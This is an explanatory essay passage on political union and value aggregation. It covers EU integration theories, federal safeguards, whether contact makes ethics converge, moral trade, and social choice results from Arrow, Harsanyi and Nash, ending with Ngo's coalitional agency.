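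The bargaining looked much as Moravcsik's theory would predict. Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain badly needed support. The northern governments could wait, so they set most of the terms. They agreed to do just enough to keep the eurozone together, at the lowest short-term cost to themselves.

But Moravcsik's theory treats each bargain separately, while Haas's explains why the governments were in this position. A single market had led to a single currency, and the incomplete currency union had created problems that no member could solve alone. Leaving the euro would have been so costly that governments chose to repair it. They first set up rescue funds outside the EU's institutions, then gradually involved those institutions more. They ended up with common banking supervision and a central bank whose president, Mario Draghi, promised in 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.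 Several governments had previously rejected such integration.

Governments did much less when they had less to lose from failure. More than a million people a year sought asylum in Europe in 2015 and 2016. Governments had legally committed to sharing out 160,000 refugees, but many refused to take part. A country far from the main migration routes lost little if the scheme collapsed, and no threat to the currency forced it to reconsider.

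### What Brexit adds

In 2016 the United Kingdom sent 43 per cent of its exports to the EU and got 53 per cent of its imports from there. Both theories would expect such a country to stay close to the EU, Haas's because leaving would disrupt decades of shared rules and Moravcsik's because of the economic interests of British business. Moravcsik called Brexit an illusion that would hardly change Britain's relationship with the EU. Before Britain left, Hooghe and Marks took his theory to imply that the country would formally leave but try to stay in the single market.

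Britain left the EU in January 2020 and the single market at the end of that year. The prediction about the bargaining was more accurate, since the EU had less to lose from a failure to agree and gave Britain few of the exceptions it wanted. Northern Ireland provides some support for neofunctionalism, since it still follows many EU rules on goods because a hard border with the Irish Republic would have been too disruptive. Neither theory explains well why a majority voted to leave.

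Hooghe and Marks explain the Brexit vote with their theory of postfunctionalism. Economic interests usually decide questions that officials and interest groups settle among themselves, but national identity can matter more in a referendum or an election campaign. The Remain campaign warned of economic damage and hardly mentioned a European identity, while the Leave campaign spoke of self-government and immigration. In terms of Alesina and Spolaore's model, many voters cared more about their distance from the capital than about the cost of a separate government.

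Postfunctionalism explains less well why the other 27 governments stayed united throughout the negotiations. All three theories are also flexible enough to fit many outcomes after the fact, as Hooghe and Marks acknowledge. The theories are therefore safer for identifying pressures for and against union than for predicting the outcome.

### Two ways for a federation to fail

The centre may take over powers that belong to the members. A river council with authority over fishing might start to regulate the towns' markets because people sell fish there, and then their schools because children learn to fish there. Or the members may shirk their obligations. The towns might under-report their catches, stop paying the wardens and eventually leave.

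A council strong enough to punish every town that cheats is also strong enough to take over the towns' powers, so it is difficult to guard against both dangers. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* describes this dilemma and suggests that Russia's central government is too strong. Such a government can take so much from its regions that they no longer benefit from belonging to the federation.

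The members could punish breaches themselves, but this works badly for small ones. Suppose a town takes two tonnes of fish above its limit. The other nine could refuse to trade with it for a year, but they would lose customers too, and preventing a two-tonne breach isn't worth that loss. The town can predict this, so it takes the extra two tonnes every year, and every other town can do the same. Bednar (2012), in *The Safeguards of Federalism*, argues that retaliation between governments is too damaging a way to prevent such minor breaches.

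Jenna Bednar, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, therefore looks to several other safeguards, each of which works better against some breaches than others. A second chamber where the towns have seats can stop the council from taking over their markets, but it does little to stop a town from hiding its catch. Courts can rule against either level but depend on others to enforce their rulings. Voters can remove a council that exceeds its powers, but they may reward a mayor who cheats on their behalf. Political parties that compete at both levels can help, because a mayor who hopes to join the council has a reason not to damage it, and council members need the support of their local branches. According to a University of Michigan summary of her work, no single safeguard is sufficient, but together they improve compliance.

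Safeguards also make mistakes, so Bednar wants them to overlap. In *Redundancy* (2012), she describes how a safeguard can react too rarely, which encourages members to take advantage, or punish too often, which makes them resent the union.

Suppose a river court misses 30 per cent of breaches and the voters miss 50 per cent. If their errors are independent, 15 per cent of breaches escape both. Suppose each also wrongly condemns 10 per cent of lawful acts. If either can impose a penalty alone, 19 per cent of lawful acts will be punished. If a penalty requires both to agree, this falls to 1 per cent, but 65 per cent of breaches then go unpunished. The towns could let either impose a small fine and require both to agree before they suspend a member. Most breaches would then lead to at least a fine, and few innocent towns would be suspended.

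A dispute between Poland and the EU shows how a court can work as a safeguard where political sanctions fail, although the EU is not a full federation. In 2017 the Polish government lowered the retirement age for senior judges, which would have let it replace many of them. The EU could impose political sanctions only if every other member agreed, and Hungary was ready to protect Poland with its veto. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took the matter to the European Court of Justice instead. The court suspended the law in October 2018, and in November the Polish government reversed it and reinstated the judges.

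In this case the centre was correcting a member. In remarks published by the University of Michigan's Ford School in 2026, Bednar stressed the opposite danger, a would-be authoritarian at the centre. Such a leader has to bring institutions, parties and the public under one authority, which is harder in a federation because states and cities have power of their own.

These safeguards work on governments that want to stay in the union but are tempted to break its rules in small ways. They could not have saved the West Indies Federation, because Jamaica had broken no rule that a court could enforce, and most of its voters believed they would be better off alone.

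## Would growing contact lead agents to the same ethics?

People who often meet may come to share values by arguing with one another. If a visitor shows a town that one of its customs violates its own principles, the town may drop the custom. People also imitate their neighbours, their teachers and the characters in foreign films, whether or not anyone has given them a reason to.

Selection can make some values more common without anyone changing their mind. Forethought notes that people who care about the distant future tend to save more, so they may come to own a growing share of the world's wealth. If they start with 1 per cent of it, and their wealth grows 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, they will own half after about 230 years.

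Groups that face the same problem may also solve it the same way, even if they never meet. Paddy rice depends on shared irrigation, so villages have to agree on when to flood and drain their fields. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) traces the more collectivist customs of China's rice-growing regions to this history of coordination.

Any of these routes could lead everyone to the same ethics, but only argument gives much reason to expect that ethics to be better than what came before. Patience, for example, gives little reason to expect improvement, because patient people may be working for a bad cause.

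### The expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer made an optimistic case in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that argument can lead people towards a shared ethics. He begins with evolution, which gave our ancestors some concern for their relatives and for those who returned favours. But people who live in groups also have to justify their conduct to one another. A hunter who wants the largest share of the meat will not persuade the others by telling them how much he would enjoy it. He might say that he took the greatest risk, but then he has to accept the same reason from anyone who takes the greatest risk next time.

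Singer compares this kind of reasoning to an escalator, because he thinks it is hard to stop once it has begun and carries people further than they meant to go. If my interests do not count for more than my neighbour's just because they are mine, then my town's do not count for more than the next town's just because they are ours. The same reasoning extends to the rest of humanity, and then to every animal that can suffer. Contact with other societies helps this reasoning along by showing people that their own customs are not the only possible ones.

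The argument is weakest when it has to extend moral concern to people whose agreement we don't need. The hunter gives his companions a reason because they could refuse him the meat, but a town with the only armed boats on the river doesn't have to give its neighbours one. Its people could also consistently hold that every town should put itself first.

Forethought points out that much past progress against discrimination and cruelty came from the victims' own protests, strikes and campaigns. Chickens can't organise, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, so moral concern for farm animals seems to have shrunk over the last century.

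### What forty years of surveys found

If contact makes values more alike, countries' values should have become more similar as trade, travel and television spread. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They used the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves of the survey, such as whether divorce is justifiable and which qualities children should learn.

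They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers within each country, and measured how widely the country averages spread around the world average. The spread tended to grow for 27 of the 40 questions, which means that countries tended to diverge on them. According to Talhelm, the spread grew by 28 per cent overall.

Answers diverged most on questions about tolerance and self-expression. The spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. High-income Western countries moved away from the rest of the world on these questions.

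Countries can diverge by moving in opposite directions or by moving in the same direction at different speeds. Jackson and Medvedev give an example of each.

| | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australians who value obedience in children | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistanis who value obedience in children | 32% | 49% |
| Gap | 7 points | 31 points |
| Canada: homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
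| Hong Kong: homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The survey added countries over the years, which could have increased the spread even if nobody's values had changed. But the result held when Jackson and Medvedev looked only at countries that had taken part in at least three, four or five waves. It also held for 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, although their divergence was detectable only between the first two decades. The average change was small, with a typical country moving away from the world's median answer by about 0.003 of the scale per wave.

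The study has other limits. Its forty questions do not cover everything people value, and the samples may miss some groups, such as indigenous peoples. The period may also have been unusual, since it followed decolonisation and included the end of the Cold War. Jackson and Medvedev used an index to identify questions about personal freedom, but *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) reports that this index does not measure the same thing in every country. That weakens their account of which kinds of values diverged, though the spread in answers to each question does not depend on the index.

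The results on contact itself are mixed. Jackson and Medvedev found no link between how globalised a country was and how unusual its values were. But countries that were close together did become more alike. The association between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 means no association. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found a similar pattern in Europe between 1990 and 2014. The formerly communist countries that joined the European Union moved towards the West, while a new cultural divide opened between the EU and its eastern neighbours. Common institutions may have made the members more alike, or the countries that joined may already have been changing.

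### Different directions or different speeds?

Other researchers have found a worldwide shift towards individualism. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis in which 39 of 53 countries became more individualist between 1960 and 2011. Kaasa and Minkov (2020) compared 18 countries in the 1990s and the 2010s in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*. Jackson and Medvedev report that the study also found a general move towards the culture of rich Western countries.

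These findings can be consistent with divergence, as Canada and Hong Kong show. If all countries are moving toward the same values but some started earlier, the gaps between them will widen at first and then close as the early starters get near those values. We would then expect divergence to slow, as it has in recent waves. But average support for these values barely changed in Asia and Africa, and Pakistan moved the other way on obedience, so some countries may not be moving toward the same values at all.

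Talhelm thinks modernisation gives people the means to live as they already wanted to, and compares it to water on a seed. In China, income per person rose from about $100 to about $10,000 between 1982 and 2020, and the economy grew slightly more in rice-growing provinces than in wheat-growing ones. Yet the correlation between rice farming and collectivist living arrangements, such as three generations sharing a home, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. If wealth made people individualistic, the rice provinces should have become more like the wheat provinces. China has only about thirty provinces, so chance could explain part of the rise, and people may live with their grandparents for reasons other than their values. Still, there is little sign here that growing rich made the two regions more alike.

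### What full convergence would require

The surveys cover forty years, and people might still come to agree after much longer reflection. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill ask whether that is likely. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. To reach one of these futures by agreement alone, people would have to converge widely on an accurate ethical view and be motivated to act on it.

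"Widespread" means most people with power come to share a moral view, and "accurate" means the view is right about what makes the future good. "Motivational" means they want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who donates to a food bank because she cares about hungry people has a good motive, but she lacks this one if she would keep donating after learning that her money could do more good elsewhere.

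Moorhouse and MacAskill do not think today's agreement is much evidence of a shared ethics. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied desires matter will both want a cure for malaria. With much better technology, the first might aim for a state of constant bliss in which people hardly desire anything, which the second would consider a disaster.

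Longer reflection could also lead people to disagree more. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to two people walking from the same point in directions that differ by 10 degrees. They are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Advice from superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) would correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but it would not necessarily lead people to agree if they start from different intuitions and trust different ways of reflecting.

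Greater wealth would not necessarily make people want to do what is best either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

### Two theories of ethics, one conclusion

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence on one ethics is more likely if realism is correct, because everyone would have the same truth to discover. But they expect that most people would find this truth strange and would not want to do some of what it requires.

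The effect of contact on people's ethics depends on how moral belief affects motivation. If believing that an act is wrong always makes people less willing to do it, they have a reason to avoid finding out whether it is wrong, just as some people would rather not hear how much they ought to give to charity. If moral belief does not have to motivate anyone, people could all accept the moral truth without acting on it.

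According to anti-realism, there are no independent moral truths. A person might then define the right view as the one they would hold after ideal reflection. But no fact settles which kind of reflection is ideal, so each person has to choose, and the choice affects which view they reach. Two people who agree that only pleasure matters must still decide which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them. If they face ten questions like this, with an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they have only about an 11 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten.

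Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the common middle position that humans would agree with one another after reflection but aliens and AI systems would not. Human nature seems too vague to settle so many detailed ethical questions. They argue that either something about the world leads very different minds to the same answers, or even humans will not agree.

Both halves of the argument rest on questionable assumptions. The anti-realist half works only if the target is narrow. If a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one, people could disagree on most of the ten questions and still be satisfied. The realist half relies on a guess that the moral truth is strange. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, makes the opposite guess, that our moral views probably cluster near the correct one.

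Why should a society aim for the best possible future if it will probably miss? The ten river towns could look for the perfect fishing policy, or they could keep fixing problems with the one they have. These two aims could conflict if a small improvement now ruled out a much larger one later. In practice, they often lead to the same actions, such as preventing any one town from taking control of the river.

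### Moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence. Perhaps only a minority will reach the correct view and want to act on it, but they could make deals with everyone else. The minority could be as small as one person in a million.

Ord calls a deal of this kind moral trade, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. He does not think animals matter morally, and he finds it a bit more convenient to eat meat. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty.

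Paul gives up a small convenience, and in return Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to the poor. The sum is modest, and the trade roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Neither would have made the sacrifice for the other's cause alone.

People can trade even if they are on opposite sides of an issue. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the gifts cancel out, so both would do better to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still make sense to both if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each sees the two gifts together as worth $500 to their own side. They should still prefer to send $2,000 to Oxfam, as long as a dollar there does more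 than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

Two sides will compromise only if each prefers the deal to what would happen without it. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies this to a struggle for power between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them, even if that means removing most wild habitats. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning complete control, and values winning at 100 and losing at 0. Fighting therefore has an expected value of 50 for each.

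But the ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species. The welfarists could offer to remove mainly the insects the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. If each side values this outcome at 60, both should prefer it to a fight. A side with an 80 per cent chance of winning would accept nothing below 80, so Tomasik expects compromises to reflect power more than fairness.

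The deal works because each side cares much more about the first things it gets than the last. Tomasik imagines an agent without this preference, who values a brain by the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all of it is worth half the maximum, so the agent would rather fight. Some people also refuse to trade things they hold sacred for money, though they may accept something else sacred in return.

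Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about agents for whom twice the resources are always worth twice as much. If two such agents want incompatible things, each values half of everything no more than a 50% chance of getting everything. Very rich people may become more like this because, once their other wants are satisfied, they may turn to wants that have no limit, such as collecting galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in 100 of the people with such unlimited wants. Altruists could then count on little more than their own small share.

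Deals would still be possible with people who are easier to satisfy. For example, those who want a pleasant life close to home could keep the Milky Way, while those who want as much happiness as possible take the distant galaxies.

### Trust, power and threats

Victoria has to know that Paul has stopped eating meat. Ord suggests that trading partners could show each other receipts or deposit money that they lose if they cheat. She will find it harder to know whether he would have stopped anyway. Even Paul may not know that, and a contract cannot settle it. People might also take up bad habits in the hope that someone will pay them to stop.

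Attempts to organise moral trade have run into legal problems as well. Before the 2012 American election, the website Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties against each other and send the matched money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts far easier to negotiate and enforce. That would help Victoria check what Paul eats, but it might not show her what he would have done without the deal.

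Concentrated power is a more basic obstacle, because people with no resources have little to offer in a deal. If one person in 1,000 holds the correct view, a ruling council of ten people chosen at random has about a 1 per cent chance of including anyone who holds it. Majority rule can also prevent deals by banning what a minority values most. In his own summary of the essay, Will MacAskill gives the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit, although someone who values only pleasure might count them among the best things money can buy.

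Threats could do the most damage. Suppose 1 per cent of resources is used to carry out threats, and each unit used this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. Even if the other 99 per cent is used well, it produces 99 units of good against 100 units of harm, so the world's total value is negative. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with good values may lose resources to people who are more willing to make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied this problem closely and are not sure that the parties could agree on a legal system that reliably prevents such threats.

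MacAskill nevertheless became more optimistic. He once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value on average. He now puts the figure at 5 to 10 per cent, largely because of the potential for trade.

### Shared norms without contact

Distance limits trade too. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Delegates from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, even if they were sent as radio signals, and the congress's decisions would take just as long to travel back. Beyond some distance, civilisations can never exchange signals.

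Some writers think that such civilisations could still share norms by working out what the others would do. Suppose two fishing towns have never heard of each other, but each knows that other towns probably exist. If each reasons that any sensible town would leave strangers' nets alone, and decides to do the same, both will follow the same rule without communicating. Philosophers call such coordination "acausal" because neither side's choice affects the other's.

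Bostrom applies a similar idea to the whole of existence in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). The cosmic host is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations in a vast universe, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. Its members may have settled on common norms, through contact or by reasoning about one another. Bostrom argues that humans, as weak newcomers, would then have moral and prudential reasons to respect those norms, and to build superintelligent AI that also respects them.

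The argument is weakest in moving from the host's existence to a norm we could follow. A large universe makes other civilisations likely, but they might have formed many incompatible agreements, or none. Even if a single set of norms exists, we have hardly any evidence of what it requires. Bostrom answers that a superintelligent AI might be better at working this out, but its builders would have to judge whether to trust its answer.

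The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a more specific guess about such norms in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). He argues that distant civilisations would rarely simulate one another in detail, because reasoning about what very many kinds of mind would accept takes fewer resources. He therefore expects the norms that emerge to be fairly ordinary. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a family's fence or a country's border, because almost any living thing or society needs some separation between inside and outside.

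Very different minds might well recognise such a norm, but it is harder to see why they would all obey it. Someone who breaks a norm in an ordinary society risks a penalty, or at least the loss of other people's cooperation. A civilisation that overruns a weaker neighbour risks neither from those who can never see it. It has a reason to hold back only if it treats its own choice as evidence of what similar civilisations choose, and cares about the result. A civilisation that expects to be the strongest wherever it goes could understand Critch's reasoning and still prefer a different rule.

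## Can differing values be combined into one set of goals?

Agents who keep different values can still trade, as Victoria and Paul did over meat and charity, but they need a new deal for each question. A group with one set of goals could answer each question by choosing the option that best serves those goals. To form such goals, the group needs a rule for combining its members' preferences, and the most familiar rule fails in a very simple case.

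### Three towns and three projects

Suppose three river towns have enough money between them for one project, and they rank the possibilities as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper town | hatchery | bridge | school |
| Middle town | bridge | school | hatchery |
| Lower town | school | hatchery | bridge |

Two of the three towns prefer the hatchery to the bridge, two prefer the bridge to the school, and two prefer the school to the hatchery. Majority voting therefore ranks the projects in a cycle. Whichever project the towns build, a majority would have preferred another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Its counterpart for judgements is the discursive dilemma, in which a group's majority judgements contradict one another. If each town picked one of the six possible rankings at random, a cycle would appear in 12 of the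 216 possible combinations, or about 6 per cent.

The towns could vote on two projects and then vote between the winner and the third. But the project that enters last would win every time, so whoever set the order of voting would choose the project.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the five conditions he wanted a rule to meet:

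- The rule works for any rankings the members might have.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if the group has at least two members and more than two options. Majority voting can produce a cycle. Awarding points avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. Suppose each town gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second, and all three projects tie on 3 points. If the upper town then comes to prefer the bridge to the hatchery, the hatchery drops to 2 points and the school stays at 3. The group now ranks the school above the hatchery, although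 no town has changed how it ranks those two.

Some groups avoid the problem because their members' preferences share a structure. If the options were three sizes of catch limit, and every town liked a limit less the further it was from its favourite, majority voting would never produce a cycle. Relaxing the demand for a full ranking helps less. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group may rank A equal to B and B equal to C while still preferring A to C, a rule can meet the other conditions, but only by giving power to an oligarchy in which every member has a veto.

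Arrow's rules also don't account for how strongly anyone feels. The upper town might be desperate for a hatchery while the other two hardly care what gets built, and the rankings would look the same as if all three cared equally. Arrow left this out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

An observer can measure the strength of an agent's preferences by offering it gambles. Suppose the upper town is indifferent between a bridge for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of a hatchery and a 30 per cent chance of a school. If we give the hatchery a utility of 1 and the school 0, the bridge has a utility of 0.7. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option whose possible results have the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

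The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used utilities of this kind to combine the members' preferences. The philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conditions of his theorem exactly. Every member maximises expected utility, and so does the group. If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it too. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

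U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where each u is one member's utility and each weight w is positive.

The argument assumes that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group is too, so the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. Suppose a group of two values a result that gives its members utilities of 100 and 0 at 60, and a result that gives them 0 and 100 at 40. A coin toss between these results has an expected utility of 50 for each member and for the group. Both members are indifferent between the coin toss and a third result that gives each of them 50 for certain, so the group must value that result at 50 as well. The same argument works for any other mixture of results, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in this example.

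### What fixes the weights?

The theorem does not establish that the weights should be equal. A utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so we could multiply all of one member's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, and the group would make the same choices. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until somebody decides how a unit of one member's utility compares with a unit of another's. For this reason, Greaves accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum. Adding the condition that the group must treat its members alike leads to equal weights, but only if their utilities can be compared on a common scale.

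Harsanyi also imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of the group. If this observer maximises expected utility, she will want the highest average utility. To work out that average, she has to compare being one member with being another, so she too needs the common scale to set the weights. In practice, members who form a union might bargain over the weights, and those with more power would probably get larger ones.

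Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different doubt, that utilities derived from gambles may not measure how well off people are. For example, a cautious fisherman might refuse a gamble on a bigger boat because he dislikes risk, even if the boat would benefit him greatly. Greaves replies that words like "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one, so she considers the dispute largely about what such words mean. The doubt matters more to someone defending utilitarianism than to a group that only wants consistent goals.

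### When the members disagree about the facts

In the theorem, everyone faces gambles with known probabilities. Members of real groups often disagree about these probabilities, and their unanimous preferences can then be a bad guide to what the group should choose.

Suppose two towns can either take 60 tonnes of fish each or make a bet, in which the upper town gets 100 tonnes if the year is wet and the lower town gets 100 if it is dry. The upper town thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a wet year, and the lower town thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a dry one. Each expects 80 tonnes from the bet, so both prefer it. But the bet yields 100 tonnes in total whatever the weather, while taking 60 tonnes each yields 120. If each town's utility is the tonnes of fish it gets, a group that gives the towns equal weight must prefer the even split, whatever it believes about the weather, even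 though both towns prefer the bet.

According to Greaves, the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont conclude that people have authority over their own tastes but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. On this view, the group can justifiably refuse the bet, since the towns agree on it only because at least one of them is wrong.

Andrew Critch has studied unions that accept such bets, in which members stake their influence on their predictions. The upper town thought a wet year four times as likely as the lower town did, so if the two start with equal weights and the year is wet, the upper town ends up with four times the lower town's weight. Each town will agree to this in advance because each expects to win. But the loser may then be in a union that hardly considers its interests, and so have good reason to leave.

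### Two agents and a cake

Even with known probabilities, maximizing a weighted sum of utilities can lead to harsh outcomes for some members. Suppose Alice and Bob are about to merge into one agent, and each wants as much cake as possible. Their utilities are linear, so the last slice is worth as much to them as the first. If Alice gets a share x of the cake and Bob gets the rest, the group's utility is w₁x + w₂(1 − x), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities.

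If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, every tenth of the cake that moves from Bob to Alice adds 0.06 and subtracts 0.04, so Alice gets the whole cake. If Bob has the larger weight, he gets it all. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between every possible division, and an offer of one extra crumb if Alice gets everything would be enough to make the group prefer that division.

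The result depends on the utilities being linear. If each extra slice is worth less than the one before, a weighted sum can favour sharing. For example, if utility is the square root of an agent's share, equal weights split the cake in half. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, she gets 80 per cent and he gets 20. The harsh cases are therefore most likely among agents with unlimited wants, the ones who worried Moorhouse and MacAskill.

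### Is it fair to toss a coin?

Suppose nobody can cut the cake. With equal weights, the group is indifferent between giving it to Alice, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the toss is better, because it gives both a fair chance. A group that agrees with Diamond cannot be maximising expected utility, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of the two results, and an average can't be higher than both.

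Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who choose on behalf of society are not exempt from the standards of rational choice. One argument on his side is that if the group prefers tossing a coin to simply giving Alice the cake, it seems to have a reason to toss again after Alice wins. It would have the same reason after every later toss.

Diamond's supporters can answer that the group remembers the first toss. Bob has had his chance, so giving Alice the cake now is not the same as giving it to her as a favour. This is a good answer, but it removes the conflict with expected utility. If "Alice wins a fair toss" and "Alice gets the cake as a favour" are different results, the group can give the first a higher utility.

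But under Harsanyi's unanimity condition, the group's utility depends only on its members' utilities, so if Alice and Bob care only about cake, fairness can't count in the group's utility.

### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

The mathematician John Nash proposed another rule in 1950. Each party works out what it would get without an agreement. The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that fallback. If Alice and Bob are cutting the cake again, and neither gets any if they fail to agree, the product is x(1 − x).

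| Alice's share | Weighted sum (0.6 and 0.4) | Weighted sum (equal weights) | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| ¼ | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| ½ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ¾ | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |

The Nash solution is to share the cake equally. It also avoids the problem of comparing utilities. If we double all of Alice's utilities, every product in the last column doubles, and the largest is still in the same row.

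If the cake can't be divided, Nash's rule is consistent with Diamond's view. Giving the cake to either person for certain makes the product of their gains zero, while a coin toss gives each an expected gain of a half, for a product of 0.25. A group that follows the rule therefore strictly prefers the toss to either certain outcome, so it does not maximise expected utility.

One problem with the rule is that it gives each party a reason to improve its own fallback and damage the other's. If Alice could get a fifth of the cake without any agreement, the product becomes (x − 0.2)(1 − x) and her share rises to 60 per cent. The solution also depends on utilities that only the parties know. If Bob's utility is the square root of his share, for example, he gets only a third of the cake, because he is easier to satisfy. He would do better to pretend that the last slice matters to him as much as the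 first.

### Richard Ngo's coalitional agency

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, used the example of Alice, Bob and the divisible cake to argue that a union of agents should not be a single utility maximiser. Once Alice and Bob have merged into a weighted sum of their utilities, nothing in the merged agent protects either of them separately. They have to foresee every situation in which the weights might matter, because they cannot later add a concern for fairness that the weights leave out. The incentive to lie is central to Ngo's argument, because the agent who builds the union can usually learn the members' utilities only by asking them.

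Ngo thinks that the members should instead agree on an incentive-compatible decision procedure, which is one that each member does best by following honestly. His example is the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. If Alice cuts unevenly, Bob will take the larger piece, so she has a reason to cut the cake in half, and neither has to tell the other how much they like cake. The example is not perfect, because if Alice knows that Bob loves icing, she can put all the icing on a small piece and keep the larger one.

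Other simple procedures include giving each member control over one kind of decision, choosing a member at random to make each decision, voting between two options, and letting one member decide whom to put in charge. A union could also use different procedures for different questions. All of these give members control that still works in situations they did not foresee. Members would therefore bargain over how to make decisions, much as the American states agreed on a constitution rather than a list of future laws.

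Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a procedure involves no chance, allows more than two outcomes and has no dictator, its members' best choices will sometimes depend on what they expect others to do, so honesty won't always be best. Random ballot voting avoids this problem. The group follows one ballot drawn by lot, as in the random dictatorships of the pollution simulation, so nobody gains by naming anything but their favourite.

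Ngo favours random ballots for questions of value, partly because they encourage compromise. Two equal factions, like Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists, may both prefer a deal to an even chance of losing, and they can agree to name that deal on every ballot. But a faction that expects such bargaining may start with an extreme demand to win larger concessions, a weakness Ngo acknowledges in his proposal.

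A procedure of this kind has no beliefs or goals of its own, so it may not look much like an agent. Ngo tries to give it both. Members could trade on a prediction market, whose prices would serve as the union's beliefs, and they could vote to set its goals. They could also bid for the right to carry out their plans, which would discourage them from exaggerating how well a plan will work. Ngo hopes that agents who bargained well would arrive at something like this arrangement, but he describes the work as vague and tentative.

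Ngo had sketched the idea a year earlier in *Coalitional agency* (2024), where he applied it to a single mind. He treated an agent's separate goals as smaller agents that protect their own interests and bargain over how the whole agent develops. A childhood ambition, for example, might keep some influence over an adult because it secured that influence early. But nobody outside the mind enforces such bargains. Ngo suggests that an agent who breaks its past self's commitments gives its future self a reason to do the same, so keeping them might be a natural point of agreement. He left open whether such a point exists. One reader complained that he had not explained what a goal is or why coalitions should be the basic model of an agent.

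### Replies to Ngo

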